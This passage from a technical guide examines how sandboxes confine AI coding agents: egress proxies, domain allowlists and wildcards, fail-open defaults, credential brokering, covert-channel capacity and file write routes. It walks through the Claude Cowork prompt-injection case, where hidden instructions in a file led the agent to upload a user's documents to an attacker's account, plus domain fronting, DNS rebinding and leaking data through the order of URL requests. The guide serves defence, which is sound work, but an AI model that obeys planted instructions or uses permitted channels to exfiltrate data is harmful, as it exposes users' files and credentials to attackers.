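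When the agent tries to open a connection, a small program running beside it passes the request to the supervisor. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of web request, replaces the agent's placeholder credential with the real one, and opens the connection from its own machine. DNS lookups also go through the supervisor, so the agent can't use them to bypass it.

An agent that takes over its own kernel can forge such requests, but it gets only what the policy allows. It can't open a connection to the supervisor's machine, because that machine opens all connections between the two and accepts none. It also can't change which machines share memory, since the firmware fixes this once both have started. If the agent found another route to the network, it would still have none of the user's credentials. Compromising the supervisor's machine would also compromise the network policy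 and the credentials, and only log entries already stored elsewhere would remain trustworthy.

The design goes further than the others because its protection holds even when the host is hostile. Abdollahi and colleagues don't claim that it prevents misuse of permitted services, and they accept that an agent cooperating with a compromised host could still pass data to the host through the timing of certain hardware operations.

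Airlock is also a prototype. It depends on an extension to Arm processors that no commercial chip offered when Abdollahi and colleagues built it. They therefore checked its functions in an emulator and measured its speed on a development board that imitates the extension in software. They showed that the software works, but they have not tested the hardware protection behind their strongest claims. Versions for Intel and AMD processors are future work.

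### When the protection cannot start

All of these mechanisms need something from the machine, such as a kernel feature, a permission or an installed program. If it is missing, the software can stop (fail closed) or carry on without protection (fail open).

GitLab's sandboxing fails open by default. Its agent jobs, which it calls flows, run unsandboxed if Anthropic's sandbox software is missing from the job's container image or lacks permission to set up isolation. The administrator's network rules don't apply to such a flow, even if the settings page still shows an allowlist.

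A checkbox labelled "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable" makes the job fail instead. The owner of a top-level group or the administrator of a GitLab installation can tick it, and individual projects can't override it.

GitLab says the checkbox doesn't guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own container image or set-up script. GitLab checks that a command named srt exists in the job, but such a project controls which program has that name. Set-up scripts also run outside the sandbox, and GitLab warns that they have access to the login tokens of the user who started the flow. Someone who can edit a project's configuration can therefore run commands with another user's credentials before the sandbox exists.

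Claude Code had the same default in May 2026. According to Anthropic, if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless the user or administrator turns on the failIfUnavailable setting. Anthropic intends that setting for organisations that require the sandbox as a security measure.

Sandlock fails closed. It won't start on Linux kernels older than 6.12, which lack features it needs, and it denies any call it can't check safely. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes a similar rule for the company's Hermes agent, whose Docker sandbox won't start if the proxy is enabled but not running. But the proxy is off by default, so the rule protects only operators who have turned it on.

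Failing open is attractive because people can keep working. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) records an outage in June in which new projects with default settings couldn't run flows. After a configuration change, flows needed a WebSocket, a connection that stays open in both directions, and the sandbox's proxy didn't support it. Customised set-ups kept working. In Prasakis's informal survey, eight of 33 current and former sandbox users said getting ports and networking to work was difficult. The respondents were mostly engineers, many of them in security, so other users may well find it harder.

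A warning may be enough for a developer watching the screen, but it offers much less protection in an unattended job, because an agent can send out a token long before anyone reads the log. Jobs that hold valuable credentials should therefore fail closed. For jobs that have to run even when the sandbox can't, GitLab recommends restricting outgoing traffic on the machine or cluster that runs them. A firewall there still works when the sandbox software is missing.

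## How does a domain allowlist decide which requests pass?

When a sandbox sends all of an agent's traffic to a proxy, the allowlist determines which requests pass. The result depends on the names in the list, how the proxy identifies the requested name, which subdomains an entry covers, which rule applies when two conflict, and which address the requested name resolves to.

### One request, step by step

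Suppose the agent runs a program that downloads `https://files.packages.example/parser.zip`. The "https" means the program and server will encrypt their exchange with a protocol called TLS.

Before it encrypts anything, the program sends the proxy a plain-text request for a connection to files.packages.example. This request doesn't include the name parser.zip, which the program will send only over the encrypted connection.

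The proxy then checks the domain name against its rules. OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy* (2026) documents the proxy for Codex, the company's coding agent. When that proxy blocks a request, it returns an error code and a reason, for example that the name isn't on the allowlist or that a deny rule covers it. This lets the operator tell a blocked request from a broken website.

If the rules permit the name, the proxy looks up its IP address, connects and passes data in both directions. The program's first TLS message usually includes the server's name in readable form. Encryption hides the rest, so the proxy can measure only how much data passes and when.

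The proxy also writes a log entry. Codex's proxy records the time, verdict, reason, server and port, but not the path or query, the parts of a web address after the domain name. Those parts sometimes contain passwords or tokens, so omitting them keeps secrets out of the log but makes incidents harder to investigate.

Some sandboxes filter traffic as it passes instead of waiting for a program to request a connection. E2B, which hosts sandboxes for agents, reads the server's name from the first TLS message on port 443 and from an unencrypted header on port 80. On other ports it can filter only by IP address.

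An operator who wants to control more than the destination can have the proxy decrypt traffic. The proxy presents a certificate in the server's name, reads the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. Programs reject that certificate unless the operator has installed the proxy's own certificate authority, which signed it, inside the sandbox.

| Step | What the proxy can read without decryption | What decryption adds |
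|---|---|---|
| The program asks for a connection | The server's name and port | Nothing |
| The proxy checks its rules | The name and port | A further check on the method and path |
| The proxy looks up the name | The server's addresses | Nothing |
| The program and server exchange data | Usually the server's name, then only the amount and timing of data | The full request and reply |
| The proxy writes the log | The name, port, time and verdict | The method and path, if the operator wants them |

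Docker's *Organization network access policies* describes rules that match a web request's method, path and query, so a company can allow access to only part of an API. The method is the type of request, such as GET to fetch data or POST to submit it. A proxy that checks only domain names has to apply the same rule to every page and account on a site.

Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it relies on the domain name that the program supplies. Anthropic warns that this may permit domain fronting, in which the program gives the proxy a permitted name but requests a different site inside the encrypted connection. Domain fronting requires a provider that serves both sites from the same machines. A proxy that decrypts the inner request can compare the two names, so the weakness is not inherent to all HTTPS proxying, as Docker has said, but only to proxies that can't read that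 request. Anthropic recommends a custom decrypting proxy to users who need a stronger guarantee.

Decryption also determines whether a read-only mode works. Codex's proxy has a "limited" mode that permits only GET and two other methods that normally don't change anything on the server. OpenAI's documentation is contradictory on whether this mode blocks encrypted connections it can't decrypt or lets them through without applying the limit. It's worth testing the mode with an encrypted POST request before relying on it.

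### Exact names and wildcards

An exact entry covers one name, so `example.com` doesn't cover `api.example.com`. Most products use an asterisk to cover subdomains, but its meaning varies. In Codex, `*.example.com` covers subdomains but not `example.com`, and `**.example.com` covers both, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. On Docker's hosted platform, `*.example.com` covers one level of subdomain and `**.example.com` covers any depth, according to Docker's *Network policies*. Anthropic explains that `*.` covers every subdomain in the cloud version of Claude Code. Copying a list from one product to another can therefore change which servers it allows or blocks.

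Products also differ on whether they accept a lone asterisk, which would match every domain name. GitLab rejects it. Codex's proxy also rejected it in March 2026, but according to OpenAI's current documentation, the proxy accepts it in allow rules, where it permits any public server that no deny rule covers.

The domain name system ignores capital letters and a final dot, so `Example.COM.` and `example.com` lead to the same server. OpenAI's *Permissions* explains that Codex converts its entries to lower case and strips final dots and port numbers. If a proxy compared the raw text instead, a variant spelling would fail to match an allow rule, which is inconvenient but safe. It would also fail to match a deny rule, and a broader allow rule could then let the request through.

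### When rules conflict

In Codex, Claude Code and Docker Sandboxes, deny rules override allow rules, so an operator can allow `*.example.com` and still block one subdomain. If no rule matches, the request fails or goes to a person for approval.

The same principle lets an organisation combine lists from several sources. In an example from Docker's *Organization policies*, a company-wide policy denies `paste.example.com` and one team's policy allows it, but the team still can't reach the site. If no rule denies a request, one matching allow rule from any policy is enough, so applying a strict policy alongside a permissive one gives the permissive result.

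Other products read rules from top to bottom and stop at the first match. Treasure AI uses this order in its agent platform and warns that a broad allow rule placed above a narrow block makes the block useless.

The following policy uses Codex's matching rules:

```
allow  api.model.example
allow  *.packages.example
deny   uploads.packages.example
```

| Requested name | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
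| `api.model.example` | Allowed | It matches an exact entry. |
| `files.packages.example` | Allowed | It matches the wildcard. |
| `packages.example` | Refused | The wildcard doesn't cover the bare domain, and no other entry matches. |
| `uploads.packages.example` | Refused | It matches both the wildcard and the deny rule, and the deny rule takes precedence. |
| `mirror.packages.example`, which leads to 10.0.0.5 | Refused | The wildcard covers the name, but the address belongs to a private network. |

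Under Treasure AI's first-match rule, the same three lines in the same order would allow `uploads.packages.example`. Moving the deny rule to the top would block it again.

### Why the address matters too

The proxy refuses `mirror.packages.example` to guard against the attack described in the previous section, in which a permitted name points to a private machine on the operator's network. Engineers call this attack DNS rebinding when the domain's owner changes the address between the proxy's check and the connection.

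Codex looks up each domain name before allowing it and refuses the request if the lookup fails, takes too long or returns a non-public address. OpenAI describes this as a best-effort check that reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Full protection would require the proxy to connect to the exact address it had checked, a technique called pinning. OpenAI advises operators who expect hostile name servers to add a lower-level control such as a firewall.

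simedw's proxy pins the address for each connection. Sandlock pins it for the whole run, which is why it can't accept a wildcard such as `*.packages.example`.

Sandlock's approach works less well for services whose addresses change. Large sites often replace servers without notice, and the operator may then have to restart the sandbox to restore access. This should disrupt short tasks less than runs that last for days. Services that use a separate subdomain for each customer or region also take more work, because the operator has to list every name. Wang and Zheng don't measure how often either problem occurs.

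Pinning each connection avoids most of this problem, because the proxy looks up the name again every time. The domain's owner can then redirect the agent to a different public server during the run, but gains little by doing so, since the owner already controls the server that receives the data.

Even a pinned address can lead to more than one website, because hosting companies often serve many sites from one address. Wang and Zheng point out that an agent allowed to contact a model provider's address might reach an attacker's service at the same address. Sandlock can check names and paths inside encrypted traffic, but only if the operator installs its certificate authority. Otherwise it treats a permitted address and port as a single destination.

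### What current products allow at the start

Claude Code and Codex each have a local version, which runs on the user's computer, and a cloud version. Anthropic describes the cloud settings for Claude Code separately, and OpenAI's *Agent internet access* does the same for Codex. The code editor Zed has its own agent, and Zed's *Sandboxing* covers the limits on that agent's terminal commands and web requests.

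| Product | Open at the start | Who can extend the list | Where the list doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, local sandbox | Only domains the user has approved | The user, unless an administrator permits only managed domains | Commands that run outside the sandbox |
| Claude Code, cloud | Package registries and other development sites | The user, or an organisation's Owner for shared environments | GitHub, outside connectors and sites tied to stored secrets |
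| Codex, local | Nothing | The user, unless an administrator fixes the list | Sessions with network access on but the proxy off |
| Codex, cloud | Nothing while the agent works | Whoever configures the environment | Set-up scripts |
| Docker Sandboxes, local | Depends on the preset the user chooses | The user, or only the organisation if it enforces a policy | Tool servers that run outside the sandbox |
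| GitLab | GitLab's own services and the local machine | Administrators, and projects if administrators permit it | Jobs where the sandbox can't start |
| Zed | Nothing | The user | Windows, where network access is all or nothing |

"Nothing" refers to the agent's commands, since the products have their own connections to their models.

Codex has the strictest default, but local users can lose its protection by changing one setting. Turning on network access gives commands unrestricted internet access unless the user also turns on the proxy. Turning on only the proxy does nothing, because the network stays off. A user who wants a restricted connection needs both settings and a list of permitted domains.

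Docker asks each new user to choose a preset. According to Docker's *Local policy*, "Open" permits everything, "Locked Down" blocks even the model provider, and "Balanced" permits common development services. Balanced includes `*.blob.core.windows.net`, Microsoft Azure's storage service, where many unrelated customers keep files. Docker warns that another default entry, `*.googleapis.com`, covers many services besides AI, and tells users to remove entries they don't need. Docker says its hosted platform applies the Open preset by default, so a user who moves a task there from a Balanced local sandbox may lose the restrictions.

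GitLab starts with a short allowlist, and administrators can add 171 recommended entries. Ten of these are wildcards, including `*.s3.amazonaws.com`, which covers storage that Amazon rents to its customers. GitLab leaves the recommended entries off by default and warns that their destinations could receive stolen data. The entries that nobody can remove include `host.docker.internal`, a name that containers use to contact the machine they run on, so operators should check which services are listening on that machine.

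A project can list additional allowed domains in a file in its code repository. GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* notes that branch protection and review of proposed changes guard this file. Without that review, an agent that edits files in the repository could widen the allowlist for its own next run. In strict mode, GitLab ignores any domains a project adds.

In Claude Code's cloud version, a user can store a key that Anthropic's proxy adds to requests for particular websites. Storing the key normally opens those websites even if they aren't on the allowlist, so an administrator who reviews only the list would miss them. Anthropic offers no way to apply one list to every member's personal environments, though an organisation can create a shared environment with a standard list.

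Zed lets users approve a website for one action, for the rest of a conversation or permanently. On Windows, its agent runs commands through a Linux layer where Zed can't enforce rules for individual sites, so a user whose agent needs one package has to give it access to the whole internet. On Macs and Linux, Zed can use a proxy to limit access to approved sites, but tools that ignore the proxy, such as SSH, may fail even after the user approves the destination.

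### Short lists and broad lists

An allowlist that omits a domain the agent needs stops it from finishing its work. In *Codex additional allowed domains doesn't work*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user explains why some website builds failed even though their developers thought they had allowed Google's fonts. The build fetches a style sheet from `fonts.googleapis.com` and the fonts from `fonts.gstatic.com`, and it fails if either domain is missing from the list. Developers rarely know every server their tools contact, and OpenAI acknowledges that finding the right domains can take trial and error.

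To reduce this work, OpenAI offers a "Common dependencies" list for the cloud version of Codex. Its 71 names include `google.com`, `microsoft.com` and `azure.com`, and few projects need all of them. OpenAI's description doesn't make clear whether these entries cover subdomains. The forum user believes that only exact names match, but the list contains `githubusercontent.com`, and GitHub serves files from subdomains such as `raw.githubusercontent.com`. If the entries cover subdomains, the list allows access to far more than 71 servers.

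Every extra allowlist entry gives a manipulated agent another service to misuse. InfoQ (2026) argues that this matters more for agents than for ordinary software, because an agent can reason about how to exploit whatever it can reach. The documentation from OpenAI and the other four companies gives no figures for how often short lists break builds or how many entries on broad lists go unused. The case for any particular list length therefore rests on anecdotes and how much an operator stands to lose.

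Several organisations have chosen something in between. GitHub's *Network Permissions* describes bundles of domains for its own agent workflows, so a Python project can allow Python's package sites without allowing those for Java or Ruby. University of Cambridge guidance recommends starting with Docker's Balanced preset and listing each project's extra domains in a file beside its code. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

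Bundles are a better starting point than one list for every language, because they match what a project uses. They can still contain unneeded entries, which an operator can find by comparing the list with the proxy's log over several normal builds. Docker's `sbx policy log` command shows which servers each sandbox has contacted, and `sbx policy check network` tests whether the current rules would permit a given domain name. An entry that never appears in the log can probably be removed, unless a rare task such as a yearly upgrade depends on it.

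## How can data leave through an allowed domain, and what reduces the leak?

An allowlist specifies which domains an agent can reach, but most domains offer more functions than the agent needs. This caused the leak mentioned earlier in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer and can read a folder that the user chooses. Its proxy blocked almost every domain but had to allow api.anthropic.com, because Cowork needs Anthropic's API to work.

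### An upload to someone else's account

The attack began with a file the user had obtained elsewhere. It contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a code that identifies which customer's account a request belongs to. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to send them to Anthropic's Files API. The proxy forwarded the request because the destination was on its list. Anthropic's server then stored the files in the attacker's account.

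Every part of the sandbox worked as designed. The proxy checked which server the request was for, but not whose account it served.

*Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security company PromptArmor, demonstrated the attack on a folder of property documents. The stolen file included parts of people's social security numbers, and no step required the user's approval. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but the more resistant Opus 4.5 also uploaded customer records in another test. PromptArmor gives no success rate, so its tests show that the attack was possible but not how often it would work.

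PromptArmor published this two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, and Willison (2026) linked to it on 14 January. Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, had already found the flaw in the tool that runs code for Claude's chat product. The tool's default network setting was called "Package managers only", but the first domain on its list was api.anthropic.com. According to his post *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October 2025, and Anthropic closed the report within an hour as a model safety issue outside the scope of its programme. On 30 October the company told him this had been a mistake and such reports were in scope.

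The classification mattered because each one suggested a different repair. If the problem is that someone tricked the model, the remedy is to make the model harder to trick. Rehberger argued instead that the default network configuration was itself a vulnerability, and he proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. In January, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported that Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine. By late May, when the company published its own account, it had adopted a repair much like Rehberger's.

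### What an allowlist entry grants

Anthropic now describes its allowlist as a "capability grant", because each entry lets the agent use every function it can reach at that domain. For example, allowing api.anthropic.com had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. Anthropic had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations.

An operator can review a list the same way, by writing down what each entry allows besides its intended use:

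| Entry | What the agent needs | What the entry may also allow |
|---|---|---|
| A model provider's API | Sending text to the model | Storing files, including in other customers' accounts |
| A code-hosting site | Downloading code | Creating public projects and posting comments |
| A package registry | Downloading packages | Publishing packages |
| A cloud storage domain | Reading one project's files | Writing to storage that a stranger rents |

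Some services also forward requests. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that lists of trusted sites are not enough, partly because a link on a trusted site can redirect to an untrusted one. Software that checks only the first address misses the redirect. An egress proxy handles redirects better, since the agent's program has to make a new request to the second domain and the proxy checks that request too. The proxy can't help if the permitted service fetches the second address itself, because that traffic never passes through the sandbox.

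### Binding requests to one account

To fix this, Anthropic added a second proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that decrypts requests to Anthropic's API. Each virtual machine receives its own session token, a temporary credential, and the proxy forwards only requests that carry it, so a request with an attacker's key fails. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch other addresses for the agent.

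Anthropic put this proxy in the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer's program. That reason doesn't rule out running the proxy on the user's computer, outside the virtual machine, because a proxy attached to a single virtual machine would also know where each request came from. An agent that gained full control of the virtual machine could interfere with programs running there, including the proxy. Anthropic says that only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would still work after that.

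The proxy can also bind requests by supplying the credential itself. In *Security boundaries in agentic architectures*, a post from the cloud company Vercel, Ubl and Arora (2026) explain that Vercel's proxy puts the credential in a header, overwriting any header of the same name set by code in the sandbox. If an agent puts an attacker's key in that header, the proxy replaces it with the user's. The operator should check whether the service also accepts keys elsewhere in a request, since replacing one header wouldn't remove those.

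Binding works well when the user's account is private, but less well on services where people publish things. An agent restricted to its user's GitHub account could still copy a private file into a public project, where the attacker could read it. The account therefore needs narrow permissions too. Ubl and Arora give the example of a customer support agent, whose tool should read only the current customer's data. If the tool instead accepted a customer number, hidden instructions could lead the agent to enter a different one.

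### Restricting methods and paths

Rules on methods and paths also leave gaps. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) includes a rule of a few lines that forwards GET requests but logs and refuses all others. This rule would have blocked the upload in the Cowork attack, but also Cowork's ordinary calls to the model, which use POST.

A path rule could allow the calls and block the uploads. But Rehberger first considered sending stolen text through the chat API, and chose the Files API because it was more effective. Blocking only uploads would therefore have left an attacker's key usable for other functions.

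GET requests can leak data as well, because websites routinely log the full addresses that visitors request, including the query. If an agent puts a password in the query, anyone who reads the log can see it. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) points out that ordinary applications encode their queries too, so a filter that flags encoded text raises many false alarms. Logs often shorten long addresses, which can hide the data from a reviewer.

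OpenAI approves complete web addresses for ChatGPT instead of whole domains. A crawler with no access to users' conversations records public addresses, and ChatGPT may fetch those automatically. For any other address, ChatGPT has to look for a different site or show the user a warning. An address containing a user's password is unlikely to be in the crawler's index, so the agent probably can't send it without a warning. The agent can't add its own text to the addresses it fetches automatically, but it could still leak information through which approved addresses it chooses to visit.

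### What inspection misses

Once outgoing requests are decrypted, a program can search them for secrets. The search works best on secrets with a known format, such as API keys, if the agent sends them unchanged. It has to cover the traffic itself because, as *Silent Egress* (2026) argues, checks on an agent's written answers miss data that leaves through its tool calls. The paper's experiments therefore measure leaks from network traffic.

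Even a message that contains nothing suspicious can carry hidden data. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) lists possible hiding places, including invisible characters, spacing, the order of fields in a structured message and small changes to images. Its monitor rewrites messages into a standard form, which destroys many of these signals without having to recognise them. It treats unsigned images and sound as suspect because inspecting them doesn't reliably reveal hidden data. The paper reports that the method removes every signal that can be destroyed without ruining the content, but can only limit one signal, the average brightness of an image.

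Inspection also creates a secret to protect, the private key of the certificate authority that the sandbox trusts. Cloudflare generates a separate, temporary certificate authority for each sandbox and keeps its key in a process outside the sandbox, so a leaked key would not expose the traffic of other sandboxes.

### Keeping secrets out of the sandbox

The Cowork attacker supplied a key, but attackers more often want to steal one. Credential brokering keeps keys out of the agent's reach. Cloudflare does this with outbound Workers, small programs that run on the same machine as the sandbox and handle its outgoing web requests.

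Suppose an agent needs to download code from a company's private server. The agent's program sends a request without an access token. Cloudflare's software intercepts the request, decrypts it if necessary and passes it to the Worker that the operator has assigned to that server. The Worker adds the token to a copy of the request and forwards the copy. The reply goes back to the agent, which never receives the token. The Worker can also look up a different token for each sandbox, so two agents using the same server have different permissions.

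Deno gives the sandbox a placeholder where a program expects an API key, and restricts the real key to named servers. Docker's *Credentials* describes a similar arrangement for SSH keys, in which programs in the sandbox can request signatures from the host but can't read or copy the private key.

Some secrets may have to stay inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes a key that connects a sandbox to OpenAI's service, which code written by the agent can read. OpenAI limits the damage by making the key useless for any other API action. OpenAI also warns that a secrets manager, a secure store for credentials, doesn't protect a secret once someone copies it into the sandbox.

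Brokering prevents theft of the secret but, as Ubl and Arora acknowledge, not misuse of the access the secret provides. If the proxy adds a token that permits deleting a database, a manipulated agent can delete the database without seeing the token.

A broker is still worth using, because an attacker can use a stolen token from any computer until somebody revokes it, and the proxy can't restrict or log that use. Misuse through a broker has to happen while the sandbox is running, and the operator can restrict and record it. The effects can outlast the sandbox, though. Under Docker's arrangement, a manipulated agent could get harmful code signed, and the signature would remain valid after the sandbox closed.

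Operators can shorten the time in which credentials can be misused. Vercel lets them add credentials while a sandbox downloads a project, then withdraw them before the sandbox runs untrusted code. Operators can also give the broker a token with few permissions, which limits misuse whether or not the agent can read the token.

Credential brokering protects keys but not files, so Vercel's claim that a compromised agent has "nothing to exfiltrate" under its scheme is true only of credentials. Vercel's example permits traffic to every domain, so the agent could send the user's source code anywhere. Deno Sandbox also has unrestricted network access by default. Protecting files depends on the allowlist and on limits to what the agent can do at each permitted domain.

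### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), published long before language models existed, describes this kind of leak. It considers a customer who runs someone else's program, called a service, on confidential data. The customer can prevent the service from reading anything else, but also needs to stop it from passing that data to the service's owner. In an embassy-style sandbox, the operator is the customer, the agent is the service, and an attacker who controls the agent is in the owner's position.

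Lampson noted that a leak usually leaves no evidence, unlike a service that does its job badly, which leaves evidence in its incorrect results. Anthropic makes the same observation about agents, where a theft through a permitted service appears in the log as a successful, authorised request.

In Lampson's classification, data can leak through storage that another program can read, through legitimate channels or through covert channels. A service's bill to its customer is a legitimate channel that can leak data, because the service can encode data in the amount and its owner also gets a copy. A covert channel is something not intended for communication, such as a program's effect on the computer's speed. Later writers often use "covert channel" for hidden messages in legitimate traffic too, but in Lampson's terms an agent's web requests are closer to the bill.

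Lampson rejected total isolation as impractical, though it would prevent leaks. He proposed instead that a confined program may call another program only if that program is also confined or the customer trusts it. Trusting it means believing that it won't leak the data or help the confined program leak it. Cowork's users had to trust Anthropic with their data anyway, but Anthropic's API failed the second part of this test. Its server would store files for anyone who had a key, so it could help a confined program leak data.

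Lampson's remedy for legitimate and covert channels was "masking", in which the customer rather than the confined program determines what goes into them. The session token in Cowork does this only for the account, and the agent still determines the rest of each request.

Masking everything can hurt performance. According to Purdue University lecture slides, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that systems could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty. For customers who could accept a small leak, Lampson had already suggested the less demanding option of limiting how much data the channel can carry.

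### How much can a choice of address reveal?

The limit on how much data an agent can leak is easy to calculate if the agent can request only a fixed set of addresses. Suppose the proxy permits *k* complete web addresses, and the agent can't add a query or any other text. The agent makes *n* requests, each to an address of its choice.

There are *k* possibilities for one request, *k* × *k* for two and *kⁿ* for *n*. Someone who reads the destination's log can tell these sequences apart, so each sequence can stand for a different message. Choosing one of *M* possible messages conveys log₂ *M* bits, which gives:

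```
log₂(kⁿ) = n × log₂ k bits
```

When an agent chooses among 1,024 addresses, each request carries 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A thousand requests carry 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, about as much as a long paragraph of plain text.

This is a maximum, and it depends on several conditions. The agent and the reader must share a code that assigns a meaning to each address. Every request must arrive, in order, and the reader must be able to tell the agent's requests from other visitors'. The reader also needs the log for all 1,024 addresses. A reader who can see visits to only four of them gets about 2 bits per visible request.

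The calculation also assumes that only the choice of address carries data. If the reader can distinguish *b* delays before each request, timing adds up to log₂ *b* bits per request. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes sending requests in batches at fixed times, which reduces this capacity. Name lookups and request headers would need their own limits.

In *A Covert Channel Using Named Resources*, Davis and Frost (2014) built a program that sent messages by visiting ordinary web pages in a chosen order. To send one byte per visit, the program needed at least 256 addresses to choose from. Two bytes required 65,536, and three required more than 16 million. They considered two bytes the practical maximum. Their receiver didn't control the websites, so it had to observe the sender's traffic before that traffic split towards different servers. An attacker who owns pages on an allowed domain can read the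 site's log instead.

Whether 1,250 bytes matters depends on what the agent holds. At 10 bits per request, an agent could leak a 256-bit encryption key in 26 requests, but it would need 24 million to leak a 30-megabyte file, which Rehberger says the Files API accepted in a single upload. Restricting an agent to fixed addresses therefore protects large collections of documents far better than it protects short secrets, which is another reason to keep keys out of the sandbox.

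### Rate limits and caches

Halving the number of requests halves the capacity. Shortening the list of addresses has less effect, because capacity depends on the logarithm of its length. To halve the capacity that way, an operator would have to cut 1,024 addresses to 32.

A rate limit slows the leak but doesn't cap the total amount of data leaked. At one request a minute, the agent in the example could still send a 256-bit key in 26 minutes. Limiting the total number of requests in a run caps the leak, but it may also stop a long task before it finishes.

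A cache keeps copies of pages and answers repeated requests itself, so the destination sees only the first visit to each address. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests either a cache or a ban on repeat visits to stop agents from using the same addresses over and over as an alphabet. The effect depends on the length of the list:

| Permitted addresses | Requests by the agent | Cache | Most data the log can reveal |
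|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1,000 | None | 10,000 bits (1,250 bytes) |
| 1,024 | 100 | None | 1,000 bits (125 bytes) |
| 32 | 1,000 | None | 5,000 bits (625 bytes) |
| 1,024 | 1,000 | Hides repeat visits | About 8,690 bits (1,086 bytes) |
| 32 | 1,000 | Hides repeat visits | About 119 bits (15 bytes) |
| 1,024 | 1,000 | Hides repeat visits and their order | 1,024 bits (128 bytes) |

The cache reduces the leak by only 13% when the list of addresses is long, because the agent rarely needs to repeat one. When the list has only 32 addresses, the agent soon runs out of new ones, and the log can't reveal even a 128-bit key. This protection requires both measures, because a short list is also weak without the cache.

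Hiding the order of requests also greatly reduces the leak. Someone reading the log then learns only whether the agent visited each address, which is one bit per address however many requests the agent makes. A proxy could hide the order by collecting requests and sending them in random order, but the agent would have to wait a long time for responses.

These figures assume that the cache keeps its copies for the whole run. Each time a copy expires, the agent gets another visit it can use to leak data. A cache that checks with the website whether a copy is still current would not protect against this leak, because each check reveals the repeat visit.

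### Reading from a local copy

An agent can reveal information through its choices even if nobody has hijacked it. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, placed links to a website they controlled on pages that agents read during research tasks. The website offered several references on different subjects, and the agent opened the one most relevant to its user's question, so the website's owner could learn something about the question from which reference the agent opened.

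The method identified the right one of four references in 93.8% of the trials in which the agent responded. By offering further choices on narrower subjects, Liang and colleagues reconstructed the concepts in users' questions with an average F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines the share of guesses that were right with the share of true concepts they covered, and 1 is perfect. This took about 6.5 rounds per question on one of their two test sets.

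Four existing defences for agents changed the score by less than 0.03, because the agent never sent any private text. None was a plain domain allowlist. A strict allowlist would have blocked the researchers' website, so an attacker would then need to control pages on a permitted domain.

Liang and colleagues' own defence downloads a fixed amount of material, chosen without using the user's private information, and lets the agent select from the local copy. The outside website therefore no longer receives the agent's individual choices. This reduced the score from 0.89 to 0.39 without extra calls to a language model, but some information still gets out.

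Operators can apply the same idea with a read-only mirror, a local copy of a package registry or a set of documentation. If the operator fills the mirror in advance, the agent's requests end at a server the operator controls, and an attacker who can read the original site's log learns nothing from them. Many mirrors instead fetch a missing item on first request, which reveals the agent's choice to the original site. A mirror filled on a schedule avoids this, but it can lack new releases and security fixes, and it will copy a harmful package if an attacker has compromised the original service.

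For a single project, the operator may not need a permanent mirror. Cloudflare's sandboxes, like Sandlock, let the operator block all web requests once the project's code and dependencies have downloaded. The agent can then work from those local files until it needs new ones. If the agent has to call a language model from inside the sandbox, that connection must stay open and needs the account check that Cowork's proxy originally lacked.

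## How do an agent's writes reach the host, and which ones are dangerous?

An agent with no network access can still affect the host by leaving a harmful file in a project folder, where a program outside the sandbox later opens it. Whether anyone can block the file first depends on how it reaches the host.

### Shared folders, clones and outboxes

The simplest route is a direct mount, in which the sandbox and the host share a folder. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that this leaves no boundary between the agent's edits and the user's files, so each change appears on the host as soon as the agent writes it. The user can only undo a change after it has been made. Docker's `sbx run` command mounts the current folder this way by default.

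Prasakis chose the same default for SideKernel because coding agents already work this way without a sandbox, and accepted the risk that the agent may edit or destroy anything in the folder. Convenience matters, since seven of the 33 current and former sandbox users in the SideKernel survey had found sharing files with a sandbox slow or difficult.

In Docker's clone mode, the sandbox mounts the user's Git repository (a project folder with its recorded history) read-only, and the agent works on a private copy inside the virtual machine. The user later fetches the agent's commits and decides whether to merge them. Clone mode protects the original from changes, but the agent can still read every file in the repository folder, including files that Git ignores, such as a `.env` file containing passwords.

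The outbox in Agent Embassy falls between these two, since its check protects only an operator who waits for the verdict.

GitHub Agentic Workflows run agents on GitHub's automation service without letting them change anything on GitHub directly. The agent submits requests, and a separate job with its own permissions carries out the ones that pass the checks.

| Route | When a change first appears on the host | Can the host refuse it? |
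|---|---|---|
| Direct mount | As soon as the agent writes it | No, the user can only undo it |
| Private clone | When the user fetches the agent's commits | Yes, by not merging them |
| Outbox | As soon as the agent writes it | Yes, if nobody uses the file before the check |
| Proposed change | After the agent has finished and the checks have passed | Yes, automatically or, for a pull request, by a person |

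In the last row, the "host" is the code repository and the account that owns it. The machine the agent runs on is temporary and matters much less.

### How GitHub carries out an agent's request

GitHub designed this system on the assumption that an agent will abuse even its legitimate channels. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) gives the example of a manipulated agent that holds no secrets but floods a project with pointless issues and pull requests. (A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which other people can review before it becomes part of the project.)

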